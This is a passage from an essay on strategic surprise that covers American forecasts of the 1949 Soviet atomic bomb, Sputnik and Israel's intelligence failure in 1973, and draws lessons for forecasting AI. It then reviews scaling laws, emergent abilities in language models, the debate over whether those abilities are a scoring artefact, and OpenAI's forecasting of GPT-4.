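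The analysts also used American progress as a timetable. They assumed that in June 1947 the Soviet programme was roughly where the American one had been in December 1942, when Fermi's team ran its first reactor in Chicago. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the analysts set "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb at January 1950, 31 months after June 1947.

This timetable left out the advantages of going second. Soviet physicists knew for certain that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known in 1942. They could read the technical history that the US government published in 1945, they had recruited German specialists, and they had spies inside the American project. The CIA's analysts did not believe that espionage had helped, and Steury finds that they still held this view in 1950. Burr estimates that espionage saved a year or two. By that estimate, the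 test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951. This is inside the official range but still two or three years before the most probable date, so espionage explains only part of the error.

A second technical assumption was about the type of reactor. To make plutonium from natural uranium, a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down, either very pure graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. By July 1949 American intelligence had firm evidence of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. In a covering note to that month's estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that a programme using only heavy water could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. He had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite but did not rule out a graphite reactor. The Soviet Union had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

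Arneson also mentioned evidence that the Soviet Union had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. Such a plant is of little use until a reactor has made some plutonium, so this suggested that the programme might be well advanced. But he pointed out that the Americans had built theirs during the war before they had anything to process in it, and that the Soviet Union might have done the same. The earliest estimated date stayed at mid-1950. This was too late, even though Arneson described the estimates as deliberately cautious, since military planners needed to assume that Soviet engineers would solve their problems reasonably quickly.

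The analysts deserve some credit for calling their first forecast "at best educated guesswork", and Soviet security was extremely tight. But within a month of the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained of an "almost total failure", which he blamed on reliance on geological reasoning. Lowenhaupt later blamed hubris for the neglect of the calcium. Steury suggests that most of the analysts, being scientists, distrusted reports from spies, and he notes that none of the office's roughly 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The failure was institutional, because the agency had collected the evidence but its forecasters did not change their minds.

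### How the Americans found out

Nobody in Washington knew about the 1949 test in advance, but the government learned of it within days because Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had asked in April 1947 what anyone was doing to detect a Soviet explosion. Nobody was doing anything, and the Air Force was given the job that September. Lowenhaupt credits early intelligence on the Soviet project with encouraging the Air Force to start monitoring.

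Many experts expected the watch for a Soviet bomb test to fail. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, thought that debris from a high explosion would be too fine and too sparse to collect. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small company, Tracerlab, calculated that the hot vapour would condense into particles big enough to collect. American tests in the Pacific in 1948 proved him right.

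From April 1949, weather aircraft flew regular routes out of Alaska carrying paper filters to catch radioactive debris. The first 111 alarms had natural causes. The 112th came from a filter flown on 3 September, east of the Kamchatka peninsula. Tracerlab's chemists separated the radioactive substances on it and used the decay of each to calculate when it had formed. The dates matched, which meant that an explosion had created all the substances at the same instant. Tracerlab's estimate of when this happened was within an hour of the true time. The debris also showed that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell, like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Truman announced the test on 23 September, which probably stunned Stalin, who had not known that the Americans could detect one.

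### What the bomb changed

In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that he did not think the country had been taken by surprise, because the error was only "a few months". This is nearly defensible if one measures from mid-1950. The chairman then read out the forecast, which gave mid-1953, and another senator called it a very bad mis-estimate.

What planners did next supports the senators. In November the Atomic Energy Commission advised Truman on whether to build a "super", or hydrogen bomb, with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Its advice, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), begins with the discovery of the Soviet explosion, which had led the commission to review its entire programme. The commissioners gave the weapon a better than even chance of working and thought it would take at least three years. They also assumed that the Soviet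 Union could probably build one in about the same time. A few months earlier, the official view was that Soviet scientists were years from an ordinary atomic bomb.

The commissioners disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two others advised against it. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to American strength, since the existing stockpile already deterred an attack, and would suggest to the world that the United States had given up on peace. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret about arms control and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. On 31 January 1950 Truman directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The same day he ordered a review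 of American strategy in light of Soviet nuclear capability. The review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which in April called for a huge increase in military spending.

The Soviet bomb of 1949 therefore meets the definition of a strategic surprise. Responsible officials had written down a forecast, it was wrong, and they changed expensive plans. It is harder to judge how much of the response came from the surprise. Burr calls the Soviet bomb one of several stimuli for NSC 68, and the Communist victory in China came at the same time. The American government would also have had to respond to the end of its monopoly if it had come in 1953, as forecast. Because of the forecasting error, the government lost the years in which it could have prepared a response.

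American officials may not have drawn the lesson. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear weapon. The Wilson Center says the timing shocked the United States. Invention & Technology reports only modest surprise, because everyone expected a Soviet hydrogen bomb eventually and the debris showed a much less powerful design.

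### Sputnik came with years of notice

Soviet plans for a satellite were public. In December 1953 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences said that a satellite was becoming practical, and in April 1955 the Soviet Union announced a commission of scientists on space travel. That July the White House promised an American satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The Soviet Union soon promised to launch its own satellite during the same period.

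Intelligence forecasts were also good. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, quote a December 1955 estimate that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought that late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if Moscow spared no expense. A new estimate in March 1957 was that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite before the end of the year, and in June, according to a CIA historical summary, the scientific office reported that a launch was imminent. Sputnik was launched on 4 October. Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in showing that it saw the launch coming. But they quote documents from the time that the government has since released, and The Space Review's *The spooks and the Sputniks* agrees that Sputnik was not a strategic surprise to the CIA.

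President Dwight Eisenhower had known enough to choose a faster satellite project than Vanguard, which his administration picked in 1955. Vanguard's rocket was still partly under development and would not be ready before 1958, while the Army had offered to launch about a year sooner with an existing rocket. Eisenhower preferred Vanguard because it looked scientific and peaceful, kept military technology out of view and did not slow down work on missiles. He also wanted to establish that satellites could pass over other countries, which would later help American spy satellites.

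Eisenhower's advisers had warned him about the likely reaction to a Soviet satellite. Richard Bissell of the CIA urged in 1954 that the United States launch first for prestige. In May 1955 the National Security Council recorded that the first country to launch would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". Nelson Rockefeller, then an assistant to Eisenhower, called it a race the country must not lose. Eisenhower did not think it was a race and expected a Soviet first to mean little.

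### Who was shocked, and what followed

Sputnik astonished the public and the press and alarmed many members of Congress, who reasoned that a country able to put a satellite into orbit might soon be able to send a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Five days after the launch, Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and few believed him. He had been worrying about Soviet missiles for years, so he learned little from the launch. James Killian, his science adviser, thought people were alarmed partly because they did not know how much their own country had under development. Secrecy had kept the public from expecting what officials expected.

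The United States still responded on a large scale. In 1958 the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) within the Defense Department to pursue ambitious research. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

If the Army had been allowed to try and had reached orbit first, the Soviet rocket would have been just as powerful and the Soviet missile programme just as far along, yet it is hard to imagine the same panic or pressure on Congress. Much of the response came from the humiliation of finishing second to a country that Americans thought backward. Some of it was also a reasonable reaction to the rocket, which showed everyone a threat that had existed mainly in secret estimates.

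This makes Sputnik an awkward example of strategic surprise, although Langan Riekhof and Lin list it as one. The president and his intelligence chiefs, the sort of decision makers their definition covers, had expected a satellite. Sputnik fits better if Congress, which controls spending, also counts as a decision maker. It also fits if the overturned assumption was Eisenhower's belief that being second would not matter. In that case, the government foresaw the technology but not how its own citizens would react. A government could make the same mistake about AI if it correctly forecast a rival's model but did not plan for the public's reaction.

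### What carries over to AI

The Soviet bomb came as a surprise in 1949 because American forecasters judged the Soviet Union's speed by their own country's history. An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If it took years to find a method, it may expect its competitors to need as long, although they now know that the method works and may be able to copy much of it. Langan Riekhof and Lin group Sputnik with DeepSeek-R1, which many commentators called a "Sputnik moment", because in both cases a rival did what the surprised side had assumed it could not.

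The uranium error also has a close parallel in forecasts of Chinese AI, where advanced chips play a similar role. Analysts in 1947 focused on uranium as the scarce input, assumed that export controls were keeping it scarce, and discounted evidence that the Soviet Union was using far more of it than they thought possible. A forecaster who starts from the number of chips a country can legally buy should at least ask what evidence would show that the number is wrong, or that the country needs fewer chips than expected.

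Physical lead times are a weaker parallel. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (Bukharin 2004) records that construction of the main Soviet weapons laboratory and the plants for bomb material began in 1946 and 1947. The programme needed mines, reactors and trainloads of calcium, all of which intelligence services could look for. AI also needs large buildings, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of thousands of chips, so outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has, but they can see much less of how the rival uses it. A better training method may leave no trace outside the company, and a new model produces nothing like the radioactive debris found over the Pacific after the Soviet test. Outsiders usually learn what a new model can do when the developer tells them or lets them test it.

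The Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik surprised people in rival countries, but their builders knew what they were trying to build. Neither case therefore bears on whether recursive self-improvement is necessary for AI to surprise its own builders.

The United States still had time to respond after the first Soviet test. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The United States already had a stockpile and used those years to enlarge it. Copying a trained AI model takes almost no time, so the gap between a first demonstration and large-scale use could be far shorter. That would reduce warning time even without recursive self-improvement.

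## The October 1973 war: surprise despite warning

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Unlike the American forecasters of 1949, who misjudged how soon a rival could build a weapon, Israeli intelligence knew in detail which weapons its rival had. It even had Egypt's plan for crossing the Suez Canal, yet the day before the attack it still put the probability of war at "low". The surprise needed no technical breakthrough, and Israel had months to see the attack coming.

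Israel needed early warning because about 80 percent of its army consisted of reservists. According to *Enigma*, a history of the failure from Brookings, a Washington research institute, planners counted on at least two days to call them up and deploy them. In 1972 military intelligence promised in writing that five or six days' warning was much more likely. At about 4.30 a.m. on the day of the attack, the director of military intelligence told the army that war would start at 6 p.m. It started at about 2 p.m., nine and a half hours after the warning, and for most of that time the army thought it had longer.

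### The warnings, April to October

Israel's best source was Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a protégé of his successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan had been selling Egyptian secrets to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, since about 1970. In April 1973 he sent the code word for imminent war and said it would begin in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence disagreed, but the army called up some reserves and moved a few units forward. No attack came. But when that month's Egyptian exercise ended, much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal.

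In early September Marwan reported that Sadat had told the Saudi king he would go to war "soon, very soon". On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan, a country officially at war with Israel, flew secretly to Israel to see Prime Minister Golda Meir. He told her the Syrian army was already in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in, but he could not give a date. Five days later the CIA passed on a fuller version of his information, which listed the Syrian divisions that were ready.

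On 1 October Egypt began a large exercise along the canal as cover for the attack. It kept the plan so secret that, of 18 Egyptian colonels Israel later captured, only four had known on 4 October that war was coming. On the Golan Heights, which Israel had taken from Syria in 1967, aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 in May, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from 2. On 5 October Soviet aircraft began flying the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers out of both countries. Israel intercepted a telephone call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow said this was because the Soviets expected an attack on Israel. In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, Gilboa, who later ran the research division of military intelligence, describes a further item that arrived that afternoon, 22 hours before the war. He calls it a warning "of a very rare kind" and says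 that many people in the profession have never heard of it.

Late that night, in London, Marwan told the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, that the attack would come the next day. He put the chance at 99 percent, leaving 1 percent in case Sadat changed his mind. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3.50 a.m. She mobilised the reserves but decided against striking first. Marwan had given the hour as 6 p.m., which he took from the Egyptian war plan. Three days earlier, however, Egypt and Syria had compromised on 2 p.m. because Syria wanted to start earlier than Egypt did.

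### The Concept

After the war the government appointed a commission of inquiry under the president of the Supreme Court, Shimon Agranat. The Agranat Commission (1974) found that military intelligence had held stubbornly to what insiders called the "conception", or the Concept. It had two parts:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and above all to put the main Israeli airfields out of action.
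- Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

The Concept began as a reasonable reading of good evidence. Marwan had reported that Sadat thought he needed long-range fighter-bombers, as well as Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv. An analyst who believed this could judge the danger of war largely by watching Soviet arms deliveries. The Israelis added their own belief that the Arab states would not start a war they were bound to lose.

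Sadat then settled on a smaller war. His army would cross the canal and advance about five miles, staying under the cover of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, so it would not have to defeat the Israeli air force first. He hoped the shock would start negotiations over the land Egypt had lost in 1967. In the months after April, Marwan told the Mossad about the new thinking on missiles. In August Egypt also received its first Scuds, which at least partly met one of the original conditions. The other condition, bombers, no longer mattered, but the analysts kept waiting for them.

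Under the Concept, every sign had a harmless explanation. The Egyptian troops were on exercise, as they had been before. Syria had massed its tanks because it feared an Israeli attack after losing 13 aircraft in an air battle on 13 September. Hussein was probably guessing, and the CIA's report was alarmist. The Soviet evacuation was the hardest to explain, since an exercise was no reason to send families home, and it worried army headquarters. Military intelligence responded with a 43-paragraph appraisal that still concluded war was unlikely.

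Israel also had taps on Arab communication lines, known as the "special means", which were supposed to give a clear alarm if the analysts were wrong. The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment* reports the scholar Uri Bar-Joseph's claim that the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told his superiors the taps were on when they were not. This check on the Concept depended on Zeira, who believed the Concept himself. He was confident that there would be no war, so he saw no reason to risk exposing the taps by using them.

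Technology played some part in the surprise. Chaim Bar-Lev, a former Israeli chief of staff, thought the Arabs had surprised Israel only in the timing of the attack, but Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, suggests that its method and place were surprising too. Israel had expected its air superiority to bring victory, and Egypt's missiles greatly reduced that advantage over the canal. The missiles were neither new nor secret, as the Soviet Union had been supplying such missiles to Egypt for several years. Langan Riekhof and Lin list the war as a surprise attack, but by their own categories the missile cover would also count as a new application of an existing weapon. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) describes Israel's ground and air forces before the war as complacent and overconfident. In the first days, Israel lost 300 of the 500 tanks it had on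 the two fronts.

### What the commission found

Besides the Concept and the misreading of the warnings, the Agranat Commission blamed Zeira's assurance that he could always give the army enough notice to call up the reserves. The army had based its defence plans on this promise, but the commission saw no grounds for making it so absolute. The promise was arguably more damaging than the Concept, because a country can survive a wrong forecast if its plans allow for one, and the army had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies with its regular forces alone. On the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones.

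The commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research Aryeh Shalev, and the chief of staff, David Elazar. It found that Elazar should have proposed a partial mobilisation at the start of that week because of the size of the opposing forces, whatever he thought the enemy intended. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because he had followed his experts' advice, and praised Meir for mobilising quickly once she was told. JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* reflects how some Israelis reacted. But Dayan had not simply deferred to the experts. He later told the American ambassador that he had felt "utter contempt" for the Arab armies' fighting qualities. Brookings describes a feedback loop in which ministers and intelligence officers confirmed one another's low opinion of the enemy.

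The surprise was strategic because the attack proved the responsible officials' written estimate wrong and forced Israel to mobilise in haste and fight for its survival. Israel won after 19 days, but about 2,656 of its soldiers died.

### Why warnings fail

The best-known study of surprise despite warning, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), was already eleven years old when the war began. Wohlstetter asked why the United States was so unprepared in 1941 when it was reading secret Japanese codes. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack but hard to pick out beforehand, because other evidence points to other possibilities and different offices hold different pieces.

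Egypt deliberately produced noise in 1973 by holding exercises that looked like preparations for war. But noise explains only part of the surprise, because the signals still reached Meir, along with a wrong interpretation of them. She heard Hussein's warning in person, and on 3 October Shalev gave her the Syrian tank figures and told her not to worry. She shook his hand and thanked him for calming her.

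The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give any. The Israeli case fits this only loosely, because the disbelief was strongest inside military intelligence and Meir acted within hours once the estimate changed. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts describes 1973 more exactly when he says that officials disregarded the raw indicators because they contradicted finished intelligence.

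Michael Handel, another scholar of the war, explained why a defender might dismiss even an accurate warning. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* describes his "risk paradox". A weak state cannot beat a stronger enemy that is alert, so it is drawn to a surprise attack. The stronger side considers such an attack reckless and doesn't prepare for it, which makes the attack less reckless. The Israelis correctly believed they would win a war, but wrongly concluded that Sadat would not start one. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* acknowledges that American analysts made the same error, because they never explored whether leaders might risk defeat for a political purpose.

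### Whether better organisation would help

The Agranat Commission objected that only one body assessed intelligence for the government. It wanted the Mossad and the foreign ministry to build up their own analysis, so that somebody would challenge the next Concept. Betts doubted that such reforms could prevent major failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, busy leaders have little time for competing assessments, and reforms decay once the memory of the disaster fades. He also pointed out that the proposals had close American equivalents. The United States already had several intelligence agencies in 1973, and they failed as well. They had relied heavily on Israeli judgement, so their agreement added little.

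Later Israeli history mostly supports him. In 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon, assuming that the country's Christians would be strong and reliable allies. The Mossad, which now had a bigger role, handled relations with the Christian militia and came to favour it, and military intelligence was reluctant to object. On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Military Strategy Magazine cites reports that Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the attack plan at least a year before and dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. The full record of that failure will not be available for years.

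Erik Dahl is more hopeful in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) because he also studied warnings that worked. At Midway in 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor, American intelligence forecast a Japanese attack and Admiral Chester Nimitz believed it. Dahl concludes that success depends more on precise, tactical information and a decision maker willing to act on it than on imagination or cleverer analysis. Marwan's last message fits this account because it named the day and moved the government within hours, which months of vaguer warnings had not done. The weakness of relying on precise information is that it tends to come late. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* adds that commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police officers who need evidence for a court may set it aside.

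The two positions are closer than they seem if surprise is a matter of degree. Dayan thought Hussein was exaggerating, but he went to the Golan the next day and ordered reinforcements, which eventually doubled the number of Israeli tanks there. Brookings credits the reinforcements with saving that front. The warning, though only half believed, made the surprise less damaging.

### Four ways to miss a warning

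The 1973 war suggests four mechanisms to look for when decision makers fail to respond to a development in AI.

1. **A fixed assumption.** Officials treat an old judgement about what a rival needs as a settled fact, and fit new evidence to it. A useful test is whether anybody had said in advance what would change their mind.

2. **False alarms that dull the response.** Elazar took the danger more seriously in May than his intelligence officers did, and nothing happened. Betts reports that he lost credibility as a result and felt unable to argue with them in October. A false alarm is also hard to recognise as false, since an attacker who learns that the enemy is ready may call off a real attack.

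3. **Evidence split between organisations.** The Mossad had the best source but no authority to challenge the army's estimate. By 5 October five of the six senior Israeli analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the country's leaders did not know this. In Washington, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern at the National Security Agency had predicted war in September and gradually persuaded colleagues. The agency's rules did not allow it to issue finished assessments.

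4. **Leaders who are told but do not act.** The record should show a warning that reached a responsible person, and then no decision to match it. A leader who hears the warning together with an expert's reassurance is a less clear case than one who ignores the experts.

These mechanisms come from a case about an enemy's intentions. Israel knew roughly what the Egyptian army could do but misjudged what Sadat would do with it. With AI, the uncertainty is often about what a system can do, and its own developers may not know until they test it. Both cases involve some of each kind of uncertainty, since Israel also underestimated what the missiles made possible, and a government may misjudge whether a foreign company intends to release a model. But a blind spot can explain a surprise only if somebody had usable evidence beforehand. If a model gains an ability that no earlier test showed any sign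 of, even an intelligence service with no fixed assumptions would have had nothing to report.

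## Abilities that appeared as language models grew

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers reported that large language models had abilities that smaller models of the same design lacked entirely. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models did not predict them. Human researchers had made the models larger by ordinary scaling, so any surprise at these abilities was not due to self-improvement. Other researchers soon objected that many of the jumps in ability came from how testers scored the answers. The debate has since shifted to how much developers can forecast about a large model from smaller ones.

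### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. The test loss is the average loss per token on text outside the training data, and a lower loss means better predictions.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a network's connections. They found that the loss follows a power law. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of data,

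loss = (*c* ÷ *N*)^0.076

where *c* is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. A similar law links the loss to computing power, with ten times as much computation lowering it by about 11 percent. These are small gains for the money, but they are very regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

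The early scaling laws were less reliable about how to divide computing power between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues thought that model size should grow much faster than the amount of text, while a later group found that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who followed Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation trained their models on too little data.

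A scaling law also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare the problem to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day. The loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, and three-digit addition is a tiny part of it, so a model can suddenly get much better at addition without visibly changing the loss.

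### What GPT-3's makers expected

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. Developers at the time usually adapted a model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) instead put between 10 and 100 worked examples into the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and did not change its parameters. In one test, they showed GPT-3 words with stray symbols between the letters, each followed by the correct word, then asked it to repair a new one. It got 66.9 percent right. Without the examples it could rarely do such tasks, so it seems to have learned them from the prompt.

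OpenAI's researchers had hoped that larger models would learn better from their prompts. An earlier model had done this only weakly, scoring 4 percent on one set of factual questions. Since the loss fell smoothly with size, they reasoned that learning from the prompt might also improve strongly with size, and they trained GPT-3 to find out. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly across the eight sizes they trained.

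Arithmetic was an exception. Ganguli and colleagues report that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time, while the version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right and the full model 80 percent. None of the models could spell a word backwards, so the largest one did not gain every skill.

The paper by Ganguli and colleagues is useful evidence of what the builders of these models understood, because its authors include Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and Jared Kaplan, who had helped make GPT-3 before they moved to Anthropic. They wrote that new abilities can appear abruptly and that "it is not clear when or why this happens". They also thought that a developer might not know most of a model's abilities even after training it, because an ability shows only when someone gives the model the right kind of input. For example, the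 makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players worked out how to make it talk about anything they liked.

Scaling laws may have made such surprises more common. They let a company predict that a larger model will have a lower loss, which gives it a reason to invest in one, but the company cannot predict which skills the model will have.

### Where the curves turned up

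Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered results from several families of models. They plotted the computation used to train each model, counted in arithmetic operations, against its score on a task. On an emergent task the score stays close to what random guessing would give, across models that differ greatly in size, and then rises well above it. Their eight main examples all used a few worked examples in the prompt:

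| Task | Where scores rose clearly above guessing |
|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² operations); Google's LaMDA with 68 billion (10²³) |
| Turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling | Around the same sizes |
| Unscrambling the letters of a word | Around the same sizes |
| Answering questions in Persian | Around the same sizes |
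| Answering truthfully when a question invites a common error | DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion (5 × 10²³) |
| Learning to use directions in a grid made of text | GPT-3 with 175 billion (3 × 10²³) |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Three models with 70 to 280 billion (3 to 5 × 10²³) |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Google's PaLM with 540 billion (2.5 × 10²⁴) |

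Some ways of using models also worked only at a large size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering gave better results than asking for just the answer only when the model had been trained with about 10²³ operations or more.

Wei and colleagues thought these thresholds could vary. GPT-3 could do arithmetic after about a fifth of the computation that LaMDA needed, and better training data could make an ability appear at a smaller scale. They thought larger models might gain further abilities, and that the obvious candidates were the dozens of tasks on which no existing model did better than chance.

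### The objection about scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models had been improving smoothly all along and that the tests made the improvement look sudden. A tester who marks a long answer right only if every token is right gives no credit for getting closer. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of *L* tokens entirely right with probability *p* to the power *L*. For an answer of ten tokens:

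| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while an increase half as large, from 0.8 to 0.95, adds 49. Someone who plotted only the middle column would think the model had suddenly learned the task, even though the right column shows errors falling steadily.

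Small tests strengthen the illusion that an ability appeared suddenly. A model with a 0.5 chance of getting each token right answers about one in a thousand ten-token questions correctly, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. OpenAI also trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so improvement across that range can look like a leap even if it was gradual.

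Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. When they generated many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact matches. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although tokens in a real answer are not independent.

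They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. When they rescored the LaMDA models' multiple-choice answers by the probability assigned to the right option, the jumps disappeared. Finally, they deliberately produced "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sufficiently harsh measure.

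Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was already improving in small models that scored no better than guessing. But they noted that this did not explain why the scores rose when they did, or predict the model size at which they would rise.

### Why a smooth curve can still cause a sudden change

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that larger models perform better but that he saw no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". The institute's article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The experiments don't support going that far, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit out of ten is useless to the customer.

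Small gains in a model's reliability can also greatly increase its chance of completing an attack. Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. As the model's reliability on each step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its chance of completing the attack rises from 11 to 60 percent. For a task with 100 steps, going from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance from 0.6 to 37 percent. A defender who only hears about completed attacks would see the ability appear suddenly, even though the model had improved gradually, much as aeroplanes gradually flew further until one could cross the Atlantic.

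How sudden the change is depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can fail repeatedly with little consequence has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, even if each attempt works only 0.1 percent of the time. The danger then comes much earlier than one would expect from a single-attempt test. A model that detects and corrects its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

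*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, adds that researchers may choose a smooth measure in hindsight, after seeing a jump and looking for a measure that would have made it look gradual. They may not have known beforehand which measure to watch, or how to translate it into the result people cared about. In the example above, a forecaster who expects 0.9 on each token and gets 0.95 has made a small error, but the forecast for the whole answer is 35 percent when the true figure is 60 percent.

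Some jumps remain when researchers use gradual measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points during training on MMLU and a Chinese equivalent. Scores stayed near the level of guessing until the training loss dropped below a certain value, and then improved. This was true for the share of correct answers, the probability assigned to the right answer and the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were right about many of the best-known examples, including arithmetic, but the general claim in their title is too strong.

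### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast the company made shortly after GPT-4's training began. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's programming skill on HumanEval, a set of problems that each require a short Python program, which either passes its tests or fails. Before training ended, the company recorded predictions based on models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were good for every group except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

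The method worked because OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Fitting a curve requires a measurable success rate, so the company used problems that every smaller model could solve at least once in many attempts. The result shows that an all-or-nothing score can be predictable, which supports the argument of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. But the method does not cover abilities that smaller models never display, which are the ones that could surprise a developer.

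OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that some abilities "remain hard to predict". On the Hindsight Neglect test, the company's larger models had done worse than its smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The report also contains no forecast for the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 percent of test takers and GPT-3.5 in about the bottom 10 percent.

### Why test scores drift away from the loss

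A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and six other researchers studied why test scores are much harder to predict than the loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result followed the amount of computation used to train it.

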